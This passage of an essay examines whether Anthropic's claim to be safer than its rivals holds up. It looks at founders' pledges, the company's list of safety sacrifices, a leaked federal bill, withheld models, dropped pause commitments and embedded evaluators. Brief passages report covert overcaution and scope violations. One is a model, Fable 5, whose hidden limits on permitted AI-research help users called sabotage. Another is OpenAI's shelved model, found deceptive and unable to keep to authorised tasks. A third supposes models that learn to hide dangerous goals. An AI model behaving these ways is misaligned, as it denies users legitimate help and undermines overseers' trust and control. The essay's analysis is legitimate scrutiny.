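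The curse works in reverse when everybody has to agree. Suppose the same five companies consider an agreement to slow down that would make them all safer, and each has a one-in-five chance of wrongly thinking it a bad deal. If all five must sign, the most suspicious company can block the agreement, and there is a 67% chance that at least one refuses. Zarkesh's concern about Anthropic's distrust of its competitors is therefore more serious for agreements on pacing than for almost anything else.

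### What the founders stand to gain

By the end of October, Anthropic had filed the prospectus for its share offering with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Before the sale, Karpf noted, the company had managed two consecutive profitable quarters and was boasting of a total addressable market of $30 trillion. A total addressable market is the revenue a company could earn if it won every possible customer, and $30 trillion is about a quarter of the world's annual output. No company will capture all of that, but an owner who believes even part of the claim has a strong financial reason to want Anthropic ahead of its competitors.

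In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had committed to match. According to Mowshowitz, the company has also made a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, it is worth around $50 billion at a $1 trillion valuation.

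These are very large gifts, and people who cared only about money would not make them. But they still leave a lot of money. A founder with, hypothetically, 1% of a trillion-dollar company owns shares worth $10 billion, and would have $2 billion after giving away 80%. If a long pause halved the share price, the founder would lose $1 billion even after allowing for the pledge. Much smaller sums would bias most people's judgement. However, someone who already has a billion dollars has little use for another, so the pledge probably reduces the financial motive by more than it reduces the money at stake.

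Pledges also do nothing about the pleasure of winning, or of being someone presidents call. And they can make Zarkesh's problem worse. Once most of a founder's shares belong in effect to charity, a rise in the share price helps malaria patients or whoever else receives the money. In the example, the pause that costs the founder $1 billion costs the charities $4 billion. The founder already had one altruistic reason to stay ahead, that Anthropic was more careful than its rivals, and now has a second. Giving the money away is much better than keeping it, but it may make a company even less able to notice that it ought to slow down.

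It would be better if the people who decide whether to pause had nothing to gain or lose from the decision. That is very hard to arrange in a company that pays its staff partly in shares, and it is also hard among the outsiders who might check on the company. Karpf observes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects evaluators who work beside its employees for a fraction of that pay to apply for such jobs eventually.

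### A bad motive doesn't make a bad argument

The "better us than them" argument could be right even if everyone at Anthropic believed it because it made them rich. Their motive would not change whether rivals exist or how safe Claude is. C. S. Lewis used the name Bulverism for assuming that someone is wrong and explaining why they hold their opinion, without first showing that it is wrong. He named it after the imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who as a child heard his mother dismiss his father's geometry argument by telling him he said that only because he was a man.

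Anyone can suggest ulterior motives, whether for Anthropic or for its critics. Amodei pointed out to Calvin that one could be proposed for every sacrifice Anthropic has made for safety. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, does not think any of them was a nefarious scheme, though he suspects that other considerations compelled the company to act in several cases. Some critics want attention, some work for competitors or for groups that raise money by sounding alarms, and some have left the company and need to feel that they were right to leave. Karpf thinks no one can give Amodei's essay on pacing a neutral reading, because readers who trust him will see responsible leadership in it and readers who think he is a huckster will see more huckstering.

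Motives matter when we have to take somebody's word. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a company has a large safety advantage. If it would announce one 90% of the time when it had one and 30% of the time when it didn't, the announcement should raise your estimate to 75%. But if it would announce one 90% of the time either way, because its business depends on saying so, your estimate should stay at 50%. The announcement could still be true, but it isn't evidence that the company has the advantage.

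It helps to separate the premises that anyone can check from those that depend on the company's word. Nobody has to trust Amodei to believe that DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1. But outsiders have to rely largely on Anthropic to learn how well it monitors its own agents or how its unreleased models behave. Suspicion about motives should focus on claims of this second kind, and the remedy is better evidence from people who own no shares in the company. By the same reasoning, a statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. One example is Hubinger's statement that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence, which his employer had no commercial reason to want said.

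### Signs an outsider can check

Outsiders can't see why a company's leaders believe what they do, and the leaders may not know either. But someone who honestly believes the "better us than them" argument should react differently to certain events than someone who holds it because it benefits them.

One such event is a rival becoming safer. A company that wants less risk should be delighted, even though its own advantage has shrunk, but one that needs the advantage to justify itself will look for reasons to discount the improvement. OpenAI provided a test in November when it published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Zarkesh calls such figures some of the industry's most closely guarded information. OpenAI released them without any assurance that others would do the same, and he sees this as an olive branch because companies could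 use the measure to agree on a pace.

Amodei published his second essay on pacing as Zarkesh was finishing his letter. 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter, says the essay ran to 4,033 words and gave OpenAI's disclosure one approving sentence, which called it a step towards a yardstick for capability. The brevity of this praise is weak evidence of what Amodei was thinking, and there are honest reasons for reserve. Zarkesh himself says that perplexity is only a very rough guide to how much harm a model could do, since later training and safety filters also matter. Better evidence would be whether Anthropic publishes the same figures about its own models, or proposes a better measure that it would accept even if OpenAI scored well on it. In Anthropic's favour, Amodei has long encouraged other companies to copy its safety practices, which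 a company that wanted its rivals to look bad would hardly do.

A company can also state beforehand what would change its mind. Anthropic and others have described dangers in their own models that would make them act. Companies more rarely say what would persuade them that a *rival* could be trusted to lead. They might name a result from outside evaluators, a safeguard the rival would have to adopt, or a period without serious incidents. Zarkesh argues that this has to come first because there will be reasonable arguments against almost any scheme for pacing AI, and even Anthropic may struggle to separate its honest objections from its competitive ones. The pairs in the Texas experiment settled far more often when they judged the case before learning which side they were on. AI companies already know their side, but they can still agree on a measure before they know who will do well on it.

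Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and he predicts that the company will revise them if they get in its way. A proposal can be good for its author and for everybody else, so the benefit to Anthropic proves little. If Anthropic wrote down now which parts it would keep even if they put it at a disadvantage, people could later check Karpf's prediction.

The most revealing sign may be how a company responds when a rival makes the same argument. Altman used a version of it against Google in 2015. A Chinese developer could use it today to say that a careful Chinese company should build powerful AI before reckless Americans do. If the argument is good, it holds for any company whose premises are true. Anthropic may reply that the Chinese company is less careful or answers to an authoritarian government, which are proper replies because they are about facts. But Anthropic should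 ask itself and the rival for the same proof that they are careful, and if it accepts its own word, it can't dismiss the rival merely for offering no other evidence.

Critics should pass this test too. Someone who discounts everything Anthropic publishes because the company sells AI ought to discount OpenAI's disclosures for the same reason. Zarkesh does so. He praises OpenAI's conciliatory gesture but warns that the company may have chosen perplexity because it expects that measure to favor it.

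## What the companies gave up for safety and what they did not

Aristotle's rash person looks brave until the danger arrives. An AI company is usually tested when safety requires a sacrifice, such as postponing a launch or quarreling with the government, and what it does then is better evidence of its character than its essays. In October 2026, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei argued in public about what Anthropic's conduct had shown.

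### Two lists

Calvin objected to how Anthropic had defended its leaked draft of a federal AI bill. In Mowshowitz's summary, Calvin was asking what Anthropic even is. He listed nine things the company had done over the past year. Four concerned building more capable models: a team designing its own chips, $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on automated AI research, and Claude coming to "lead" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Two concerned weaker safety rules. The others were a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed Claude's hacking incidents on a set-up error, the comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill.

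Amodei replied that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. He then listed actions that he said had helped safety and hurt the business, including strict biological safeguards, the delayed release of the Mythos models, a clash with the US Department of War, a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and support for SB 53, a California law on AI transparency. He thought these far outweighed Calvin's examples. He called the chips, the deals and the research spending ordinary business, and defended the changed safety rules as necessary for flexibility. But he accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better, and took responsibility for them.

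In Mowshowitz's reading, Amodei does not think three errors are obviously too many, since the right number is not zero. That is reasonable, but honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the company that makes them, and all three of these favoured Anthropic. The letter made its models look safer, the comment justified its lead, and the bill would have made its models harder to block. If an honest mistake is as likely to hurt a company as to help it, three mistakes will all help it one time in eight.

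Calvin picked those three from a year of conduct, though, and he was looking for self-serving examples. Anthropic has also made mistakes that lost it goodwill. In June it released a model, Fable 5, with hidden safeguards that made the model less helpful with some AI research. Pearl (2026) recounts in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* that users were outraged and that the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Even this mistake could be read as self-serving, because some of the people it hampered were building their own models.

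Three questions help in judging each sacrifice: how much the company gave up, whether a company that cared only about profit would have done the same, and whether outsiders can check. Counting the items on each list settles nothing, since a multi-billion-dollar contract and a careless remark are not the same size. For a complaint, the first two questions become how much the company would have given up by taking the safer course, and whether a company that cared only about safety might have acted the same way. It also helps to separate losses of money from losses of competitive position, because a rich company can give up a great deal of money without falling behind.

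### Filters against biological weapons

Amodei wrote that Anthropic has very strong biological safeguards partly because of worrying results in "uplift" trials, which measure how much further people get with a dangerous task when a model helps them. He added that the company had seen and blocked possible attempts at misuse. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) had reported in September that the company blocked multiple accounts for use that could support bioweapons development.

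Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, or filters. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei put their cost at close to 5% of the cost of running some models. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with less than a third spent on serving customers. Five per cent of a third of that bill is just under $150 million, so the filters probably cost less than that over the six months.

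The filters may cost Anthropic more in lost customers. A biologist with a harmless question that Claude refuses to answer can take it to a competitor. Mowshowitz, who generally worries about too little caution, calls the filtering "crazy aggressive". Nobody outside the company knows how many sales it has lost this way. But the filters hardly affect Anthropic's position in the race, because they restrict how customers use a finished model and don't slow the training of the next one.

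A company that cared only about profit would want some filters too. If terrorists planned an attack with Claude's help, the lawsuits and political reaction might put Anthropic out of business. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and an engineered pandemic could do many times that much damage. A company that cared only about profit would therefore filter less than it should, and Anthropic is paying to protect other people with any filtering it does beyond that level.

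Anthropic's biological safeguards are a real sacrifice, but only of money. Outsiders can partly check the safeguards by asking Claude about dangerous biology and seeing whether it refuses, and biologists complain when it refuses too much. These tests and complaints don't show whether the filters would stop a determined attacker. Outsiders learned of the eleven-month gap in the classifiers from Anthropic itself.

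### The bill Anthropic drafted

The draft bill is the most useful item on Calvin's list, because the leak let people read what Anthropic had proposed in private. Anthropic had published a plan for regulating AI in mid-2026. Some congressional offices asked how the plan would look as law, so the company wrote a draft and showed it to a few of them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" when the draft leaked in October. They thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

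Two parts of the draft drew most of the objections. It would have overridden, or preempted, much state law on AI. And to block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, with the support of an independent evaluator's assessment. Critics thought this burden of proof was too high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, adds that the government would probably rely on information from an evaluator the company had chosen.

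A safer draft would have hurt Anthropic's business on both points. Narrower preemption would have required it to obey more state laws, possibly including strict ones it had campaigned for. With a lower burden of proof, the government could more easily have blocked a model the company had spent billions on.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, gave some reasons why a company that cared only about safety might have written the same draft. Some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass a law unless it limits regulation somewhere, so getting a strong national standard could require a little preemption. A power to halt models could also be abused. Amodei added another argument in a long December post, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He thinks agencies that can block a release at will often grow lax because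 nobody forces them to be rigorous, while those that must justify themselves to a court tend to be stricter.

Amodei may be right about officials, but his argument is for making them justify a decision, which they could do after stopping the model. Mowshowitz wants the government to take the model down first and let the company challenge the decision quickly in court, which would keep the discipline that Amodei values. Cimino had compared the proposed procedure with the rules for urgent chemical and workplace hazards, and Mowshowitz objects that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He also denied that the bill was the strong national standard that could justify preemption. He thought it was stronger in places than a similar proposal but not clearly better than passing nothing.

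A company devoted to safety might have accepted some preemption, but it would probably have made dangerous models easier to stop. Anthropic promised within days to revise the preemption language. It was less definite about the burden of proof. Cimino said only that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

In December Amodei admitted that Anthropic should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill and that the preemption was too broad. He also wrote that he had never read the text, because it was not a serious attempt to get a bill passed. For a serious attempt, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. He had worked that hard in 2024 on SB 1047, the failed California bill, spending many hours a day on it for several weeks while running a company of 500 people.

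If the chief executive didn't read the draft, he probably didn't plan its self-serving clauses. But Aristotle thought that unprepared conduct reveals character, and if Aristotle was right, a draft the chief executive never checked reflects what his staff do by habit. On the most important point, how hard it should be to stop one of Anthropic's own models, they wrote something that suited Anthropic. One draft is weak evidence of a habit, and a tougher next draft would make it less worrying.

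### Models held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations access first so that they could repair their systems, and it gave up months of ordinary sales of its best model. A company interested only in profit might have done something similar if it was short of chips, since large models are expensive to run. It might also have wanted the publicity, since calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises its abilities.

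Outsiders could easily confirm that Mythos was not on sale, but they could not tell how much of the delay was due to caution. A company that keeps a model from its customers can still use it for its own research, so it can delay a release without losing any of its lead. The delay may even extend the lead, since competitors can't study or copy the unreleased model.

OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported the decision in September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

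OpenAI lost some sales and had to admit an embarrassing failure when it held the model back, but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was probably short. It also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Businesses don't want an agent that deceives them, and another incident like the Hugging Face attack in July would have been very damaging. Outsiders know that OpenAI did not release the model, but they have to rely on OpenAI and on journalists' sources for how badly the model did in the tests. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

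In one respect, OpenAI's decision is more relevant than Anthropic's to the danger of losing control, because OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over how the model itself behaved, while Anthropic withheld Mythos mainly over what people might do with it. OpenAI is also one of the rivals whose supposed carelessness is used to justify Anthropic building frontier AI. A company that drops a launch after bad alignment tests is not the reckless competitor that the "better us than them" argument depends on, though one shelved model doesn't make OpenAI as careful as Anthropic. Anyone who credits Anthropic for withholding Mythos should also credit OpenAI for withholding Astra, and should consider Anthropic's safety advantage slightly smaller as a result.

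### Customers and governments

In a February 2026 statement, Amodei said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, though outsiders have only his word for the figure. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to turn these customers away. It has accused Chinese developers of training their models on Claude's outputs, and it gains little by selling to customers who copy its product. Its support for limits on chip exports to China is also partly in its commercial interest, since the limits hold back competitors as well as an authoritarian state. However, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI was ceasing to support the limits, so American AI companies evidently don't all see them as good for business.

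The dispute with the Department of War is harder to explain commercially. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with both the government and military contractors. The refusal won Anthropic admirers, no doubt including some customers, but a company that defies its own government can't know how far the government will go. Of everything on Amodei's list, this looks most like courage in the ordinary sense, and outsiders can verify it because the department retaliated in public. But Anthropic was opposing misuse by a state, which is little evidence of whether it would slow down if its own models became too dangerous.

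Support for SB 53 falls between these cases. The law mainly requires transparency, which takes little extra effort for a company that already publishes long safety reports. Amodei says Anthropic wrote a stronger early version, and that the bill's author had to weaken it until at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. He says Anthropic then pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key part in passing the strongest state law so far, in Illinois. He says this work caused some of the government's hostility.

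The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company might soften a bill it thinks will otherwise fail and strengthen one it thinks can pass. Amodei proposed changes to SB 1047 because he believed the original had no chance of passing. Most lobbying happens in private, so outsiders can't easily tell a realistic compromise from a convenient one. Anthropic could help by publishing its stronger draft of SB 53.

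### Chips, research and candour

Anthropic's share filing lets outsiders check the size of the computing deals. Downing reports that the filing describes chip contracts worth $800 billion, well above Calvin's figure. Downing also reports that Anthropic used most of its computing power in the first half of 2026 for research and development.

If Anthropic had bought fewer chips, it would have lost its place at the frontier, the one thing on either list that it has clearly declined to risk. Yet a company that cared only about safety could have bought just as many, if it believed that it had to be at the frontier to do any good. Amodei makes this point when he writes that many of Calvin's complaints follow from Anthropic's basic theory of how it helps. We therefore can't tell from the contracts whether he sincerely believes the theory. Since he now wants the industry to go more slowly, how Anthropic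 uses the chips from now on, and whether it orders many more, would be better evidence.

Automated AI research is a harder case for him because it is the activity he most wants to slow. Anthropic has limited other people's use of Claude for it. Pearl quotes a company spokesman, Edwin Wee Arbus, explaining that Anthropic held back some AI research skills when it trained Fable 5.2, which was released in November. One of these skills was writing kernels, the code that makes AI calculations run efficiently on chips. The limits left Fable 5.2 about as good at such work as an earlier model, Opus 5.5.

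This could be a sacrifice, since researchers pay for models that are good at research, or it could be a way to hamper competitors, as many users suspected. The answer depends largely on whether Anthropic's own researchers work under the same limits. If they do, the company has slowed itself along with everyone else. If they use a model without the limits, the company has protected its own lead while reducing the risk to the public from amateur attempts at recursive self-improvement.

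The letter to Congress involved no such sums. A franker account of the hacking incidents would have caused Anthropic some embarrassment in front of people who might regulate it. The set-up error was real, so the letter was not a fabrication, and Anthropic later walked it back. But Anthropic needed two attempts at a kind of honesty that should be easy for a company that asks the public to trust its reports on its own models.

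### What a record of sacrifices can show

Suppose, to simplify, that there are three kinds of AI company. The first cares only about profit. The second will spend a great deal on safety but will never give up its lead. The third would give up its lead if safety required it. You don't know which kind Anthropic is, so you give each a probability of a third. Then you learn about a record of sacrifices like Amodei's. Suppose the first kind of company would have such a record 10% of the time, and each of the other two 90% of the time. The probability that Anthropic cares only about profit then falls to about 5%, and the probability of each other kind rises to about 47%.

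The figures are invented, but changing them makes little difference to the main result. However long the list grows, it cannot separate a company that would give up its lead from one that never would, so long as both would have made every sacrifice on it. Amodei's list is good evidence against the cynical view that safety at Anthropic is only marketing. It is very weak evidence that Anthropic would let a rival pass it. (Delaying its next large training run comes closer to that kind of evidence.)

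Amodei answers that if Anthropic does more good from the frontier, as he believes, giving up the lead would usually be a mistake, and nobody should demand a mistake as proof of good character. This is consistent, but by this reasoning Anthropic need not make the one sacrifice that would distinguish devotion to safety from devotion to winning. The remark "You can't do safety from second place" expresses the same idea more bluntly. Amodei regrets how Anthropic handled the remark, but he has not given up the idea.

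People who keep track of what they have given up may also feel entitled to the next advantage. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Amodei's statement that his examples far outweigh Calvin's shows a little of this attitude, because a strict biological filter does not make a dangerous model easier to block.

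### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics jointly published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject the company's attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good.

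The Center for AI Safety organised it, and by 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably be fatal, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, both signed. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, as saying that the signatories are united by their fear of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

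The signatories usually quarrel, so their agreement is impressive, but they may have signed for different reasons. Someone who wants AI to develop faster can object to Anthropic's influence over regulation without thinking its models especially dangerous. Some signatories also have interests of their own, though that doesn't make them wrong. Thomas Wolf helped found Hugging Face, which distributes the open models that strict rules might limit, and Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company.

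The "better us than them" argument requires only that Anthropic be *safer* than its rivals, not that it be *safe*. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available and still not be good enough, and most of the signatories could agree without weakening the argument. The statement's reference to "races" weakens it more, because the extra hurry could outweigh the benefit of Anthropic's care.

Anthropic seems not to have answered the statement directly. In December, Amodei responded to a related complaint from Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI. Bullock had written that Anthropic's leaders always said sensible things about AI laws, but that it was time to judge them by their actions, according to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). Amodei strongly disagreed with Bullock's account and described years of work on legislation. Many readers took this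 as a confession. One asked why the head of a private company was designing American law and accused him of trying to control who may develop AI.

Political work is hard to count as a sacrifice. Amodei gave up a good deal by spending hours on SB 1047, but those hours also gave him influence over the rules for his own industry.

In the same post, Amodei promised that Anthropic would support compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement, and powers to hold back a model on safety grounds. He also promised to support federal law that serves mainly as a minimum, leaving states free to go further. He wrote that people would soon see Anthropic keep its word. That promise would be tested if Congress took up a bill that had all of these provisions and looked likely to delay one of Anthropic's own models, since the text of a bill is easier to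 judge than the motives of the people who lobby for it.

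## Promises to stop, slow down or join a rival

A company that builds dangerous AI only because others would do it worse should be able to say what would remove that reason. Joseph Rotblat joined the work at Los Alamos to counter a German bomb, so he knew to leave when it was clear by late 1944 that there wasn't one. OpenAI and Anthropic have each described circumstances in which they would stop, slow down or step aside, and some of these promises are now old enough to see what has happened to them since.

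### OpenAI's offer to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The details would vary, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

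This promise is unusual because it describes a "them" that OpenAI would accept. Keeping it would also have merged two competing teams, which Armstrong and colleagues thought was the most helpful way to make a race safer. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

But OpenAI itself was to judge whether a rival shared its values and how likely the rival was to succeed. Anthropic was the obvious candidate. In January 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away. If OpenAI had agreed, and had expected Anthropic to get there first, the typical trigger would have been met unless OpenAI judged that Anthropic didn't share its values. Competitors tend to think badly of each other, and a company that thinks badly of its rival can always escape such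 a promise.

In April 2026 OpenAI issued new principles that left out the promise, Euronews (2026) reported. Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring". That is a respectable reason to drop the clause, since joining forces with the leader concentrates power. The clause was also written for a case where one project pulls ahead, and by 2026 several companies were close together. Still, the late-stage race that OpenAI had feared in 2018 was now much nearer, so the promise disappeared from its principles at about the time it might have mattered. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, with the clause in it.

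### From following the frontier to leading it

Anthropic's early restraint was vaguer. By Zarkesh's account, after holding back the first Claude in 2022, the company meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Some outsiders took this for a promise. One of them, commenting on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls complaining to many Anthropic employees that the company had broken a promise not to push AI capabilities forward. Many of the employees disputed the complaint.

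They couldn't settle the argument, because nobody had said what would count as accelerating the frontier. By September 2026 even the terms of the dispute were out of date, since Karpf could describe Anthropic as winning the race. In November Amodei wrote that the company had at many points given up revenue or substantial chunks of its commercial lead for its mission, which implies that it was no longer trying to avoid having a lead.

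Amodei's bacteria comparison can be used to defend the change. If the models of 2023 were too simple to teach anyone much about alignment, hurrying past them wasted little research time, and what matters is how long researchers have to study models that can plan and deceive. But the hurry continued after the models became worth studying, and it had led the companies' investors, customers and rivals to expect the next model soon.

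### What the scaling policy promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was much more definite. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarised it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptably low. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the policy defined capability levels and the safety and security measures each required. If a model reached a level before the measures were ready, Anthropic had to wait. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to pause training temporarily "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures.

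The LessWrong commenter says that Anthropic employees explained more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", and that outsiders should hold the company to it. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged to be let go. This worked because the crew controlled the ropes and had wax in their ears, whereas Anthropic could change its policy itself.

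Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which was announced and took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, the company confirmed that it would no longer pause scaling or delay new models even if their development outran its safety measures, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it was reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new policy contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, rules for risk reports and their external review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. By 8 July the company was on version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

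Anthropic had replaced its duty to stop with a duty to explain. The new duty has been useful, because METR needed risk reports to review. But under the new policy, a bad review leads Anthropic to improve the report rather than to stop. When METR found one of the reports inadequate in May, it expected a revision.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it itself found reasonable. But he thought that if Anthropic was never going to keep the promise, admitting this was more honest than silently breaking it later, and much more honest than rewriting the policy just before a release.

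Competition is the weaker of the two reasons the company gave. A promise to pause matters only when somebody else might get ahead, and Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made this one. The lack of regulation is a better reason, because in 2023 a company could reasonably hope that if it committed itself, governments would soon impose similar limits on its competitors, and by 2026 they mostly had not. That helps to explain why Anthropic would want to be released from the promise, but not why it let people rely on the promise without mentioning that it depended on new laws. The commenter quotes a concession that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic had promised to pause alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

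### "We would stop"

One condition remains, which Amodei stated in November. He wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and added in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The condition makes sense because if nobody can build AI safely, a careful company has little or no safety advantage, and "better us than them" gives it no reason to continue. But safe AI could be possible without being achievable in the time available. Somebody might be 95% sure that people could build safe superintelligence given fifty years, but only 30% sure that Anthropic will manage it in the two years that the race allows. That person would have an excellent reason to stop, even though Amodei's condition would not apply.

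It is also hard to think of evidence that would trigger it, because when one safety method fails, researchers can always try another. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic is not clearly on track and METR's criticism of its risk report both count against the claim that Anthropic *will* build safely, but neither shows that safe AI is impossible. Stronger evidence might be a run of models in which each attempt to train out a dangerous goal only taught the model to hide it better, though even then an optimist could hope the next technique would work.

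Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that good practice and a moderate amount of caution can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify the race to the top. If he is right, Anthropic's promise to stop depends on the belief it would find hardest to give up. Anthropic would do better to tie the promise to an observation. For instance, it could promise to train nothing larger if outside researchers plant a hidden goal in one of its models and its own staff fail to find it within three months. The test might be badly designed, but people could see whether Anthropic had failed it.

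### Plans for slowing everyone down

Since September 2026 Amodei has put more of his effort into slowing the whole industry. His first essay on pacing proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in every frontier company, limits on the pace agreed between companies and governments in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as anyone can verify it. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators at once. Amodei stressed that pacing means taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, and having outsiders confirm it, rather than halting training.

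The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing differently, as moderating *when* AIs above a given level of capability are developed in a given place. The difference could matter if AI speeds up safety research along with everything else. Companies might then align each model properly, satisfy Amodei's definition and still reach superintelligence within months. Amodei also wants the public to have time to deliberate, and faster alignment research wouldn't speed up legislatures.

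Altman replied the same day, agreeing on the need to pace development and promising that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his reply. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law. Two days later Altman wrote that companies need not wait for a waiver or legislation to begin. He said that OpenAI now writes safety cases, explicit arguments that a step is safe, before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly (Constantin, 2026). Older policies had concentrated on the release of finished models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he said the shift would have drawbacks but would be worthwhile.

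On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a single page calling for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legal rules, although it mentions that laws may follow. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. On the same day, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

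Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture by late November. Their job is to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors have government backing. Without it, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

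METR has published findings that embarrassed the company hosting it, which Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, did not do for Enron's investors. But METR has also let Anthropic remove evidence from a report, and it can't stop a training run. If a company makes a definite enough promise, an evaluator without legal powers can tell the public when the company breaks it.

### A yardstick and a delay

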